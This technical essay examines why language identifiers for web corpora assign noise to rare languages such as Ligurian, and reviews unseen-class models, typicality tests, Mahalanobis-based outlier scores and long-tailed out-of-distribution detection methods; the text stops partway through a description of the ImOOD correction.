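Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on HPLT 3.0, report in *OpenLID-v3* that some of its classes accumulated large amounts of non-language and of text in unknown languages, even after filtering. They call this the "trash bin phenomenon" and give Ligurian, a Romance language of northwestern Italy, as the example.

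The evidence for Ligurian is weaker than the name suggests. Ligurian was not among the 23 inspected languages, and Fedorova and colleagues don't count how much noise was labeled as Ligurian. In the released dataset, 76% of the Ligurian documents come from Wikipedia, so the filters may have removed much of the noise before release.

In a collection of translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, OpenLID-v2 assigned the Ligurian label to 31% of the samples marked as Occitan. Four of the seven "Occitan" translations turned out to be in Francoprovençal, which isn't one of the languages OpenLID-v2 can identify. Francoprovençal and Ligurian are Romance languages from neighbouring regions, so Ligurian was at least a reasonable label.

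Dent and colleagues typed a sentence in Louisiana Creole, a French-based language with a few thousand speakers, into Google Translate. The system had no class for Louisiana Creole and labelled the sentence as Bambara, a West African language, even though it supported Haitian Creole and French. This is only one example, and the same paper reports that automatic translation on social media often mistakes Louisiana Creole for French. So text in the same unsupported language can be assigned to a rare class or a common one.

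### A noise class, a threshold and a second classifier

For OpenLID-v3, Fedorova and colleagues added a class for text that isn't language. Its training examples were random character sequences in various scripts and noise from the web. They also tested a threshold, already used in HPLT 3.0, that withholds the label if the highest class probability is below 50%. As a further check, they accepted a label only if GlotLID, a classifier with about 2,000 languages, gave the same one.

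The table shows results on two test sets. FastSpell contains web text in easily confused languages, and UDHR contains translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A false positive for a language is a text wrongly labeled as that language. The rates are averages over languages.

| Classifier | False positives per 10,000, FastSpell | Recall, FastSpell | False positives per 10,000, UDHR | Recall, UDHR |
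|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLID-v2 | 42 | 90.1% | 3.0 | 96.9% |
| OpenLID-v2 with threshold | 39 | 89.1% | 2.5 | 96.7% |
| OpenLID-v3 | 29 | 90.3% | 1.8 | 96.2% |
| OpenLID-v3 with threshold | 25 | 89.6% | 1.5 | 96.4% |
| GlotLID | 35 | 91.0% | 0.9 | 96.9% |
| OpenLID-v3 with threshold, if GlotLID agrees | 15 | 87.8% | 0.45 | 94.6% |

The new version has fewer false positives than the old one, but it also has more training data and merges some similar languages, so the noise class may explain only part of the improvement. The threshold removes only 14–17% of OpenLID-v3's false positives. In most of the others, the classifier gave the wrong language a probability above 50%, even though it had almost 200 languages to choose from.

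These test sets contain no noise and only languages that all three classifiers cover. A separate test on Scandinavian languages is a better guide to outliers, because it uses the whole UDHR collection, and well over half of those texts are in languages that at least one classifier does not cover. The published F1 scores imply that OpenLID-v3 wrongly labelled 34 texts as Swedish without the threshold and two with it. For GlotLID, which has classes for many more of these languages, the numbers were one and zero. The threshold was therefore much better here at catching languages the classifier does not cover than at catching confusion between those it does. Swedish is a common class, so these outliers did not all go to rare languages.

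Requiring two classifiers to agree reduces coverage. On a test set of Italian regional languages, this requirement removed 45% of the Venetian samples but hardly any of the Ligurian or Friulian ones. On posts from Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the two classifiers never agreed, so the combination identified none of the three languages. The HPLT project still chose the combination for its next dataset, HPLT 4.0.

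Some real language also ends up in the noise class. Fedorova and colleagues found that rambling, ungrammatical speeches in transcripts of parliamentary debates were especially likely to receive the "not a language" label. The classifier treated these extreme members of a known class as outliers.

### False positives at web scale

A rare language's dataset can fill up with wrong pages even if the classifier has no preference for rare classes. If a share $x$ of all pages is in the language, and the classifier has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then the precision of the collected dataset is

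$$\frac{xr}{xr + (1-x)f}$$

Caswell and colleagues imagine a language with 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion. A classifier with 99% recall finds 9,900 of them. If it also mislabels 0.01% of all other pages as that language, it adds 10 million wrong pages, so only about 0.1% of the resulting dataset is in the right language.

An ordinary test would not reveal this. On a test set with equal numbers of texts in 200 languages, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 98%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in ten million for even half of the web dataset to be correct. The lowest average rate that Fedorova and colleagues report on any of their broad test sets is one in 100,000, which would still add a million wrong pages.

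This calculation depends on how rare the language is on the web, not on how many training examples it has. A language with a million training sentences but only 10,000 web pages would have the same problem. The base rate therefore explains why so much of each dataset is wrong, but not why classifiers labeled PDFs as Varhadi and web addresses as Fula.

### Why each language attracts its own noise

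Classifiers assign some text to a rare language because it happens to share n-grams with that language. "Essa" is the fifth most common four-letter sequence in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, and it also occurs in the English word "essay". Half of the sentences that Caswell and colleagues' classifier labelled as Oromo were English sentences containing "essay" at least three times. Repetition within a single word can have the same effect. The classifier labelled an M followed by a long string of Es as Pular, a West African language.

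Unusual spacing can also make a classifier assign text in a common language to a rare class. Some people write with a space after every letter, which breaks up the n-grams the classifier relies on and makes the text an outlier within its own language. Most of the "Chechen" dataset was Russian written like this, and much of the "Lambadi" dataset was Telugu.

Hash collisions may add to the problem in OpenLID and GlotLID. Both use fastText, a method that gives each word and n-gram a list of numbers, adds the lists and feeds the result to a linear classifier. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2023) describes the original OpenLID's settings. Words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences get no list of their own, so garbled text depends on its n-grams of two to five characters. The classifier stores the lists for these n-grams in a million slots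 and chooses each slot with a hash function, which works like a fixed random draw.

The 26 letters of the basic Latin alphabet alone can form 11.9 million five-letter sequences, or about 12 per slot. A sequence that never occurred in training will probably share a slot with one that did, and the classifier will then treat it as evidence for the language associated with the other sequence. This could make the label for a garbled string almost arbitrary. But sharing slots gives rare languages no obvious advantage, and Fedorova and colleagues don't measure its effect.

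Thin coverage in the training data is more likely to make a classifier favour rare classes. The training text for a small language often comes from one or two sources. Caswell and colleagues found that some of their training text, especially from Wikipedia, contained many special characters and articles generated from census templates. If the few examples of a language look odd, odd text from other sources will resemble them.

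GlotLID, for example, labelled a handful of texts as Montenegrin or as Chakavian, a Croatian dialect. Fedorova and colleagues point out that the texts had irregular syntax and kept repeating the word for "and". Both features are typical of poetry, which is overrepresented in the training data for both labels. The shortage of examples matters here because it leaves each class with little variety, and no heavy tail is involved.

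### What re-balancing adds

Developers usually re-balance the training data, because a classifier that used true frequencies would almost never choose a rare language. Dent and colleagues give an example in which English makes up 40% of texts and a rare language one in a million. Even if a text is 100 times as probable in the rare language as in English, it is still 4,000 times as likely to be English.

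The original OpenLID samples each language in proportion to its share of the training data raised to the power 0.3. In the example, this would reduce the 400,000-to-1 prior in favour of English to about 48 to 1, making the rare language about twice as likely as English. With equal priors, it would be 100 times as likely. The rare language gets the same boost when the only evidence for it is an accidental n-gram in noise.

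In OpenLID's training data, English has 7.5 million lines and the smallest class, South Azerbaijani, has 532. Sampling reduces this ratio from about 14,000 to 1 to about 18 to 1, so training uses each South Azerbaijani line about 800 times as often as each English line. Dent and colleagues describe a double bind in which text without clear features still tends to be labelled as a common language, while the classifier may learn to recognise a rare language from a few shallow features that also occur in noise.

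Caswell and colleagues compared their results with OSCAR, a web dataset whose fastText classifier was trained without repeating examples of rare languages. Among OSCAR's 30 smallest datasets, the median share of sentences in the right language was 89%, far above the 5.5% in their own crawl. This fits the idea that re-balancing draws noise into rare classes. But the two projects used different parts of the web and different languages, and half of the 30 OSCAR datasets had fewer than 40 sentences. Some OSCAR datasets were also entirely noise, even though the training data wasn't re-balanced. All 61 "Neapolitan" sentences and all 42 "Somali" ones were mislabeled.

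### Does the number of training examples matter?

Caswell and colleagues made every language's dataset the same size before training, so the effect of sample size can't be isolated from their results. If they did this by repeating sentences, as their comparison with OSCAR implies, the smaller languages still had less varied text. Repeating sentences removes the heavy tails even from a predictive classifier, so the noise in Varhadi and Fula isn't evidence for or against the tail-ratio rule.

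The rule doesn't directly apply to most of these systems. *CommonLID* (2026) lists eight language identification systems, and only CLD2 uses naive Bayes. In naive Bayes, smoothing can bias the classification of unseen text towards classes with little training text. GlotLID and OpenLID-v2 learn the boundaries between languages directly, without estimating class densities.

Ligurian also had more samples than Yiddish, the smallest class in OpenLID-v2, which had 923. But Yiddish uses the Hebrew alphabet, so a classifier is unlikely to assign it noise in Latin letters, and a size effect could still exist among languages that share a script.

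On clean text in known languages, class size is a poor predictor of how often a label is wrongly assigned. The original OpenLID mislabeled 1.13% of test sentences in other languages as Modern Standard Arabic, which had 7 million training lines, and 1.09% as Egyptian Arabic, which had only 52,327. Most of these errors were probably confusion between varieties of Arabic. Across all 201 languages, Burchell and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between the number of training lines and the F1 score. They suggest that some of the smallest languages score perfectly because their test sentences closely resemble their training text, an advantage that wouldn't carry over to noisy web pages.

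A direct test would vary the number of distinct Ligurian training sentences while keeping their sources, their total weight in training and all other languages the same. If the system labels noise as Ligurian because it was trained on too few Ligurian examples, it should do so less often as the number of sentences grows.

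## Can an explicit unseen class or a typicality test catch the outliers?

The "not a language" class in OpenLID-v3 needed examples of noise, and it may miss outliers that look different from those examples. A Bayesian classifier can derive an unseen class from its prior without any examples. A typicality test rejects any input too far from every known class. Both the Bayesian unseen class and the typicality test can catch outliers far from the data, but they work worst around the rarest classes.

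### A class with no examples

A Dirichlet process mixture is a model with no fixed number of classes. After $N$ labelled examples, the next input starts a new class with probability $\alpha/(N+\alpha)$, where the designer chooses $\alpha$. Otherwise it joins a known class with a probability proportional to that class's number of examples. In the version that Linderman and colleagues use, the class probabilities for an input $x$ are

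$$P(k \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} N_k \, p(x \mid D_k) & \text{for a known class } k \\ \alpha \, p(x) & \text{for the unseen class} \end{cases}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of examples in class $k$ and $D_k$ stands for those examples. The density $p(x)$ is the prior predictive density, which averages over all the means and variances that the prior allows.

The unseen class follows the same formulas as a known class with zero examples. With a conjugate prior of strength $\nu_0$ on a single feature, it has $\nu_0$ degrees of freedom and a known class has $\nu_0 + N_k$. By the tail-ratio rule, the log-odds of the unseen class against class $k$ grow like $N_k \log|x|$. Every known class has at least one example, so the unseen class has the highest posterior probability far from the data in every direction.

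To add an unseen class to the 500-against-5 example, we need a proper prior. Suppose classes typically have a standard deviation of 1 (an assumption given the weight of four virtual examples), and their means vary around 0 with five times that spread. With $\alpha = 1$, the unseen class has a probability of about 0.2% before we see the input.

| Input | Rare class | Common class | Unseen class |
|---|---|---|---|
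| −10 | 0.008% | practically 0 | 99.99% |
| −5 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 97.6% |
| −4 | 0.2% | 59% | 41% |
| 3 | 44% | 55% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 67% | practically 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.8% | practically 0 | 98.2% |

With the same prior, adding the unseen class lowers the rare class's probability at −10 from over 99.9999% to almost zero. It hardly changes that class's probability at its mean of 3.

### Why protection is weakest near rare classes

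A class with few examples has a predictive density close to the prior predictive density, so it is hard to distinguish from an unseen class. Far enough out, each doubling of the distance multiplies the odds in favour of the unseen class by $2^{N_k}$, which is 32 for a class with five examples and 2 for a class with one. If the rare class had a single example at 3, it would get 6% of the probability at 10, instead of 1.8%. The common class gets less than one in a million at −7, which is equally far from its own mean.

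The boundary around a rare class also depends more on $\alpha$ than the boundary around a common class does. With $\alpha = 1$, the classifier assigns points to the left of −4.1 and to the right of 6.5 to the unseen class. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 moves the left boundary, next to the common class, only to −5.2, but it moves the right boundary, next to the rare class, to 10.7. Re-balancing the known classes to a weight of 500 each, with $\alpha$ still at 1, also moves the right boundary to 10.7, so the classifier again assigns everything between the common class and 10.7 to the rare class.

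The standard non-informative prior can't supply an unseen class. With no examples, the average over all means and variances is infinite at every $x$, so $p(x)$ isn't a distribution. Making a proper prior vaguer doesn't solve the problem either, because it spreads the unseen class over a wider range. The class's density near the data then tends to zero, and the classifier assigns points there to the known classes. The designer therefore has to assume something about what new classes look like.

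### The link to relative Mahalanobis distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance, the outlier score that Linderman and colleagues relate to their models, already comes close to this calculation. The plain Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from a class mean, in units that allow for the spread and correlation of the features. The usual squared version is

$$\mathrm{MD}_k(x) = (x - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu_k)$$

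where all classes share the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The features come from a trained network, and an input counts as an outlier if even its nearest class is far away.

This works for outliers that look very different from the training data, but often fails for near outliers, such as photographs of similar but unknown objects. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined why in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. The outliers were farther away than ordinary images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, they were about as far away as ordinary images, but these directions contributed much of the total distance and obscured the difference.

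Their fix was to subtract a background distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$, which uses the mean and covariance of the whole training set without regard to class:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(x) = \mathrm{MD}_k(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x)$$

Directions that don't distinguish the classes nearly cancel out. The adjusted distance raised the AUROC, the chance that a random outlier scores as more unusual than a random ordinary input, from 75% to 81%. On DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, it raised the AUROC from 53% to 69%. With large pretrained networks that Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned on the known classes, the plain distance often did about as well.

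The difference between the two distances is, up to a constant and a factor of two, the log ratio of a class density to a background density. In a Dirichlet process mixture, the log-odds that an input belongs to any known class are

$$\log \sum_k N_k \frac{p(x \mid D_k)}{p(x)} - \log \alpha$$

which contains the same kind of ratio, with the prior predictive density as the background. Linderman and colleagues prove that the two scores nearly agree if the classes share a covariance matrix, are equal in size and have many examples each, and if their means are spread widely compared with their members. A gap of up to $\log K$ can remain for $K$ classes, because the mixture adds up the evidence for all classes while the distance uses only the nearest. On ImageNet the scores were almost perfectly correlated.

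With skewed data, an outlier can score as more ordinary than a typical member of either class. In the 500-against-5 example, the whole training set has a mean of 0.03 and a variance of 1.08, so the background is nearly the same as the common class. An input at 10 is very far from the background and much closer to the rare class, so its relative distance is −42, where lower means more ordinary. A typical member of the rare class scores −8, and a typical member of the common class scores 0. Every input from about 1.5 to 71 scores below zero, so a threshold that accepts ordinary members would accept all of them. A background based on the spread of the class means, with each class counted once, would avoid this. The problem should also be smaller when there are hundreds of classes and none dominates.

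According to *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relative Mahalanobis distance also depends on statistical assumptions that often don't carry over between datasets, and it becomes less effective with many features because their correlations are hard to estimate.

### Four versions of the unseen class

The shared covariance matrix is the assumption that Linderman and colleagues wanted to relax. They compared four models:

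- The tied model gives all classes the same covariance matrix. Its densities are normal, and the unseen class wins far out because its mean is the least certain.
- The full model gives each class its own covariance matrix, with a shared prior whose strength the data determine.
- The diagonal model gives each class its own variances but ignores correlations between features.
- The coupled diagonal model adds one scale factor per class, which raises or lowers all of the class's variances together.

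They added the scale factor because an ImageNet class tended to have above-average variance in nearly all features or below-average variance in nearly all of them.

The simulations used two features and ten classes of 20 examples each. When the classes differed a lot in shape, the models with separate covariances detected outliers considerably better than relative Mahalanobis distance, and the full model did best. The tied model matched relative Mahalanobis distance, as the theory predicts. A simpler alternative, which estimated each class's covariance matrix with no shared prior, worked well only when every class had enough examples. The simulations favoured the new models because the classes came from the full model and the outliers came from its prior predictive distribution, whereas real outliers may not resemble classes drawn from that prior.

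The main test used ImageNet-1K and 768 features from a vision transformer, a common type of image network. The near outliers came from two collections of photographs similar to ImageNet's, and the far outliers came from three less similar ones. Accuracy was measured on ordinary test photographs.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, near outliers | AUROC, far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 80.90% | 75.80% | 86.30% |
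| Mahalanobis distance | 80.41% | 78.97% | 92.57% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 80.41% | 80.03% | 92.59% |
| Tied model | 80.41% | 79.28% | 92.70% |
| Full model | 76.78% | 70.66% | 86.31% |
| Diagonal model | 76.54% | 80.60% | 90.85% |
| Coupled diagonal model | 76.52% | 80.98% | 90.72% |

The coupled model detected near outliers best, but it beat relative Mahalanobis distance by less than one percentage point. It was worse on far outliers and misclassified about four more ordinary photographs in every hundred. The small gain on near outliers also depended on rotating and rescaling the features first. On the raw features, the coupled model scored 79.48% on near outliers, slightly below the 79.98% for relative Mahalanobis distance.

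The full model probably did poorly because it overfit, since it has to estimate nearly 300,000 variances and covariances for each class. It stopped getting better at detecting outliers beyond about 128 features. On CIFAR-10, which has ten large classes, the full model was the best of these methods, scoring 90.63% on near outliers and 93.50% on far ones, compared with 89.83% and 92.42% for relative Mahalanobis distance.

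These experiments don't test rare classes. ImageNet-1K is roughly balanced, with about 1,300 training images in most classes, and the CIFAR classes are equal in size. AUROC also measures only how well a score ranks inputs. Changing $\alpha$ shifts every score by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect AUROC, but it would change how many outliers a working classifier rejects. In the worked example, AUROC would be the same whether the boundary was at 6.5 or 10.7.

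### Testing the distance from each class

A typicality test doesn't need a prior for new classes. For each class, it computes the input's typicality, which is the share of new members of that class that would lie at least as far out as the input. It rejects the class if this share is below a chosen cut-off, and if it rejects every class, the input counts as an outlier. Hanka used such measures in *Atypicality Based Measures for the Identification of Counterfeit Aspirin* because the usual discriminant functions must assign every tablet to a known brand.

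For a class with $n$ examples and $d$ features, let $D^2$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance based on that class's own sample covariance matrix. If the class is normal, the quantity

$$\frac{n(n-d)}{d(n^2-1)}\, D^2$$

follows an F distribution with $d$ and $n-d$ degrees of freedom for a new member. Konigsberg and Frankenberg confirm by simulation that this is the right formula for an input that wasn't among the examples. With one feature, it is the square of the Student-t variable behind the predictive distribution. The test requires more examples than features, unless the classes share a covariance matrix or a prior supplies the missing information.

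Aitchison and Dunsmore's textbook *Statistical Prediction Analysis* (1975) presents the same calculation as an atypicality index, the probability that a new member of the class would be more typical of it than the input is. The NAG software library computes the index from a beta distribution, which gives the same answer as the F distribution. An index of 0.99 corresponds to a tail probability of 1%. According to the library's documentation, an index close to 1 for every class suggests that the input comes from a class missing from the training set.

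The table gives the farthest distance that passes the test for a single feature, in sample standard deviations.

| Examples | Cut-off 1% | Cut-off 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The limit is much looser for a rare class, especially at strict cut-offs. In the 500-against-5 example with a cut-off of 0.1%, the common class accepts inputs between −3.3 and 3.3, while the rare class accepts everything from −6.4 to 12.4. An input at −6 therefore passes the test for the rare class, and the classifier labels it as rare with 99.6% confidence. The test does catch the input at −10, and with a cut-off of 1% it would also catch the one at −6.

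The rare class needs the looser limit so that the test wrongly rejects the same share of new members from each class. If the classes are normally distributed, that share is 1% at the 1% cut-off, whatever the class size. Applying the common class's limit of 2.6 standard deviations to the rare class would reject 7.7% of its new members. Sharing one variance estimate between the classes would narrow the rare class's range at the 0.1% cut-off to between −0.6 and 6.6, but the test would then reject many genuine members if the rare class really has a larger variance.

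Adding classes also makes an outlier harder to catch, because it is caught only if it fails every class's test. A single class with three examples accepts a range 73 standard deviations wide at the 0.1% cut-off, which could cover most of the other classes and much of the space around them.

### Skulls from groups that aren't in the reference data

Ambergen applied the test to a skull about 100,000 years old, found in Border Cave in South Africa in the 1940s. He compared 11 of its measurements with those of modern skulls from four African peoples, divided by sex into eight groups of 34 to 55 skulls each. Assuming the skull belongs to one of these groups, the class probability is 75% for San (Bushman) men if all groups share a covariance matrix, and 94% for Zulu men if each group has its own.

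The tail probabilities were below 5% for all eight groups, whether the groups were assumed to share a covariance matrix or to have separate ones, and Ambergen concluded that the skull was typical of none of them. With a cut-off of 1%, the skull would have counted as typical of at least one group, because the largest tail probability was 2.5% with a shared matrix and 4.6% with separate matrices. Ambergen also estimated the share of each group that lies as far out as the skull, with approximate confidence intervals. With separate matrices, the estimate was 0.26% for both the 41 San men and the 55 Zulu men, but the upper limit of the interval was 32% for the San men and 15% for the Zulu men, mainly because of the difference in sample size.

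Forensic anthropologists often use FORDISC, a program that reports both class probabilities and typicality. Its reference data cover over 16,000 individuals, but they are largely North American, which makes the program less reliable for other groups, according to *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology*. *Evaluation of ancestry from human skeletal remains* states that the program can't find the right group if a person's home region is missing from the reference data.

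A low typicality doesn't prove that the label is wrong. In *Identification of a decedent in a 103-year-old homicide case*, FORDISC compared a skeleton with four groups and gave "White male" a class probability of 92% and a typicality of at most 1%. A 5% cut-off would have rejected this label, even though it agreed with an earlier examination of the hair and other remains. The man may have been an extreme member of the group.

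A high typicality doesn't prove that the label is right, either. *Diversity aboard a Tudor warship* reports FORDISC results for crew members of the *Mary Rose*, which sank in 1545. One man was closest to a modern sample of Hispanic men, with a class probability of 61% and a typicality of 0.82. He can't have belonged to that sample's population, yet no reasonable cut-off would have rejected him. The same study notes that FORDISC's developers accept any typicality above 0.05, while another archaeological study excluded skeletons below 0.7. If the model is right, a cut-off of 0.7 rejects 70% of the people who belong to a group.

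Konigsberg and Frankenberg raise a different objection, about people of mixed ancestry. They constructed an artificial skull with measurements between those of two very different groups, the Buriat of Siberia and Easter Islanders. The tail probability was below 0.01% for both groups, as it was for a real Zulu skull that belonged to neither, so the typicality test can't distinguish a mixture of the two groups from someone from outside both.

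To do this, they simulated 10,000 skulls from the two groups combined and measured how deep the artificial skull and the Zulu skull lay inside that cloud of points. A skull's depth is the smallest number of simulated skulls on one side of any flat cut through its point. The artificial skull had an estimated depth of 3,777 and the Zulu skull a depth of 0. For a classifier whose inputs can be mixtures, such as documents in two languages, comparing each input with one class at a time would mark many legitimate inputs as outliers.

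### Reassigning inputs with low evidence

Ultsch and Lötsch mark an input as uncertain if its evidence, the denominator in Bayes' rule, falls below a single limit used for all classes. One version sets the limit at 1% of the highest evidence anywhere, which for a single normal class is about three standard deviations from the mean. Another uses a method from business statistics that separates "the important few" values from "the trivial many", which puts the limit at about two standard deviations.

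They then offer two ways to handle an uncertain input. "Reasonable Bayes" leaves it unclassified, and "plausible Bayes" assigns it to the class with the nearest centre. In the height example, the first method would leave a giant unclassified and the second would label the giant male.

On the C18Cer blood data, the remedy raised average accuracy over 100 resampled datasets from 68.8% to 68.9%, a gain far smaller than the variation between datasets. For comparison, labelling everyone in the original data as healthy would be right 74.7% of the time. The gain was clearer for the blood cells, where accuracy among the tenth of cells with the lowest evidence rose from 81.5% to 91.4%, or by about one percentage point over all cells. Ultsch and Lötsch credit "reasonable Bayes" with this gain, but that method leaves some of these cells unlabelled, and they don't explain how they counted those cells.

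A limit on the evidence has the opposite effect on rare classes to a typicality test. Because the evidence includes the class priors, it is low even at the centre of a rare class. In the 500-against-5 example, the 1% limit marks every input to the right of 3.5 as uncertain. The classifier assigns inputs up to 3.1 to the common class, which leaves only those between 3.1 and 3.5 for the rare class. If the rare class's true mean is 3 and its true standard deviation is 1, this range contains about 15% of its members, compared with the 46% that the classifier would recognise without the limit.

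Reassigning the uncertain inputs to the class with the nearest centre repairs this damage, since everything to the right of 3.5 goes back to the rare class. Inputs to the left of about −3 go to the common class, so the heavy tail no longer matters. But outliers at 10 and −10 also receive labels again, and both labels are wrong. The nearest centre can also be the wrong choice for an extreme member if one class is truly wider than the other. Switching a measurement from grams to milligrams can change which centre is nearest, because differences in that measurement then count a thousand times as much. Scaling distances by a shared covariance matrix would avoid the dependence on units.

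### When abstaining is better

Whether to reassign depends on how many uncertain inputs belong to a known class at all. Let $q$ be that share, let $a$ be the accuracy of reassignment among them, and let $c$ be the cost of abstaining relative to a cost of 1 for a wrong label. Reassigning is cheaper on average if

$$1 - qa < c$$

If reassignment is 91.4% accurate, as the cell data suggest, and every uncertain input is a real cell of a known type, reassigning is worthwhile whenever abstaining is more than about 9% as bad as a mistake. If half of the uncertain inputs are debris or unknown cells, that threshold rises to 54%.

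The share $q$ also changes with distance. A limit at two standard deviations marks about 4.6% of the members of a normally distributed class as uncertain. If one input in 10,000 is an outlier, members outnumber outliers among the uncertain inputs by more than 400 to 1, so it makes sense to reassign nearly all of them. At ten standard deviations, almost every input is an outlier. A classifier could therefore reassign inputs just beyond the first limit and abstain beyond a second, farther limit. The second limit is hard to place for a rare class, because five examples aren't enough to tell whether an input nine sample standard deviations away is an outlier or an extreme member of a class that is wider than the sample suggests.

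Abstaining is safer when a wrong label does much more harm than a missing one. Leaving a web page out of a Ligurian dataset does little harm, but thousands of pages of noise can ruin it. A blood test with an uncertain result can usually be repeated. Forcing a label makes more sense for cells in a carefully prepared sample, where an expert has already checked that every cell belongs to a known type.

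## Can a network learn to reject outliers without rejecting its rare classes?

Neural networks face the same conflict as typicality tests. New members of a rare class look unfamiliar to a network trained on few examples of that class, so a detector strict enough to reject most outliers also rejects many of these members. A more lenient detector keeps more of them but also accepts more outliers. *DNN-GDITD* (Chudasama, Surisetty and colleagues, 2024) mentions a self-driving car that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and notes that such cars encounter fewer yellow lights than red or green ones. However, the moon's colour alone may explain that error.

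Since 2022, researchers have tried to ease this conflict by training networks on examples of outliers. Detection scores have risen a lot, but papers seldom report how many members of each rare class a detector rejects.

### What the tests measure

Most papers use CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT, which has 100 classes ranging from 500 images down to 5. Many also use ImageNet-LT. For the CIFAR sets, the test outliers come from six collections: textures, house numbers, two sets of scenes, Tiny ImageNet, and the CIFAR set not used for training.

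The main measure is again AUROC. The second is the false positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95, which the papers define differently. Liu and colleagues define it as the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VMF-GOS*, define it as the share of ordinary images that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. Both papers quote identical figures for older methods, so one of the definitions must be wrong for those figures.

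The second definition fits the reported numbers better. Wei, Wang and Zhang's *EAT* reports an FPR95 of 9.87% on house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR10-LT. At the threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers, the network correctly classifies 84.39% of the ordinary images it keeps. When the threshold rejects exactly 10% of ordinary images, that accuracy is 84.40%. The two accuracies would be unlikely to agree so closely unless 9.87% were also the share of ordinary images rejected at the first threshold.

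On this reading, FPR95 measures the conflict as the share of ordinary images a method rejects when it catches 95% of the outliers. For PASCL, the first method designed to handle outliers and rare classes together, that share is 67% on CIFAR100-LT.

Such a detector can score well when accuracy is measured only on the images it keeps. With textures as outliers, VMF-GOS correctly classifies about 88% of the CIFAR100-LT images it keeps, and EAT about 74%. But VMF-GOS keeps only 15% of the ordinary images and EAT keeps 32%, so VMF-GOS correctly classifies about 13% of all ordinary images and EAT about 24%.

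Some papers also report accuracy on rare classes. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split the classes into a common half and a rare half. Their accuracy figures cover every test image, whether or not the detector would reject it. A network could therefore label images from rare classes accurately while its detector rejects most of them. If 100 classes have the same number of test images each, a detector that rejects 5% of ordinary images could reject every image from five classes.

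### Training with auxiliary outliers

Auxiliary outliers are unlabelled images that belong to none of the known classes. For the CIFAR sets, researchers usually take 300,000 from a huge collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. The standard method, outlier exposure, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\tilde{x}) \,\|\, \mathcal{U}\bigr)\right]$$

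where $x$ is an ordinary image of class $y$, $\tilde{x}$ is an auxiliary outlier and $p$ is the network's output. The first term rewards correct labels. The second is zero when the network gives every known class the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After training, low confidence is a sign of an outlier.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, outlier exposure raises AUROC from 72% to 90% on CIFAR10-LT, from 61% to 73% on CIFAR100-LT and from 54% to 66% on ImageNet-LT. Few later refinements have produced gains as large. But networks often make low-confidence predictions for members of rare classes too, and these can resemble the flat outputs they learn to give outliers. On CIFAR100-LT, a network trained with outlier exposure correctly labels 61% of images from the more common half of the classes but only 18% from the rarer half.

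### Separating rare classes from outliers

PASCL (2022) adds contrastive learning, which pulls the features of similar images together and pushes those of different images apart. It applies this only to rare classes and auxiliary outliers. Compared with outlier exposure, it raises accuracy on the rare half of CIFAR100-LT from 18% to 27%, but AUROC by only 0.4 percentage points.

Open-sampling, also from 2022, gives each auxiliary outlier a random label from the known classes and picks rare classes more often, which evens out the classes across the whole training set. A network that learned these labels perfectly would give outliers higher probabilities for rare classes, but these would be spread over many classes, so its confidence in any one of them would stay low. On CIFAR100-LT, Open-sampling has a better AUROC than PASCL (74.4% against 73.3%) but a worse FPR95 (78% against 67%).

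Other methods give outliers their own class, like the "not a language" class in OpenLID-v3. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) explain in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* that a network with $C$ known classes gets an extra output and is trained to assign all auxiliary outliers to it. COCL (2024) combines such a class with steps that separate outliers from common classes differently than from rare ones.

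EAT uses several outlier classes because it is hard for one class to cover very different images. For CIFAR100-LT, Wei and colleagues suggest 30. The auxiliary outliers are unlabelled, so at each step the network assigns each of them to the outlier class it currently rates most probable. The outlier score is the total probability of these classes. EAT also cuts out parts of rare-class images and pastes them onto auxiliary outliers, which teaches the network to recognise the object instead of its background.

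An outlier class can make the conflict worse, because it is usually by far the most common class. In several of these methods, outliers make up half of each training batch. On CIFAR100-LT, which has about 11,000 ordinary training images, the prior odds would then favour the outlier class by about 22 to 1 over the largest known class and 2,200 to 1 over the smallest. Unless the method corrects for this, a member of the rarest class needs 100 times as much evidence as a member of the largest to avoid rejection.

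### How ImOOD corrects for class frequency

Liu and colleagues build a correction of this kind into a framework called ImOOD. A detector estimates $P(\text{in} \mid x)$, the probability that an input belongs to any known class. Multiplying this by the classifier's probability for class $y$ gives the probability that the input is an ordinary member of that class:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, \text{in})\, P(\text{in} \mid x)$$

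ImOOD then asks what the detector would have estimated if all classes had been equally frequent. As in logit adjustment, it divides each class's probability by the class frequency $\pi_y$, and it also multiplies by a factor $\gamma_y(x)$. Adding up the classes gives

$$P^{\text{bal}}(\text{in} \mid x) = \beta(x)\, P(\text{in} \mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_y \gamma_y(x)\, \frac{P(y \mid x, \text{in})}{\pi_y}$$

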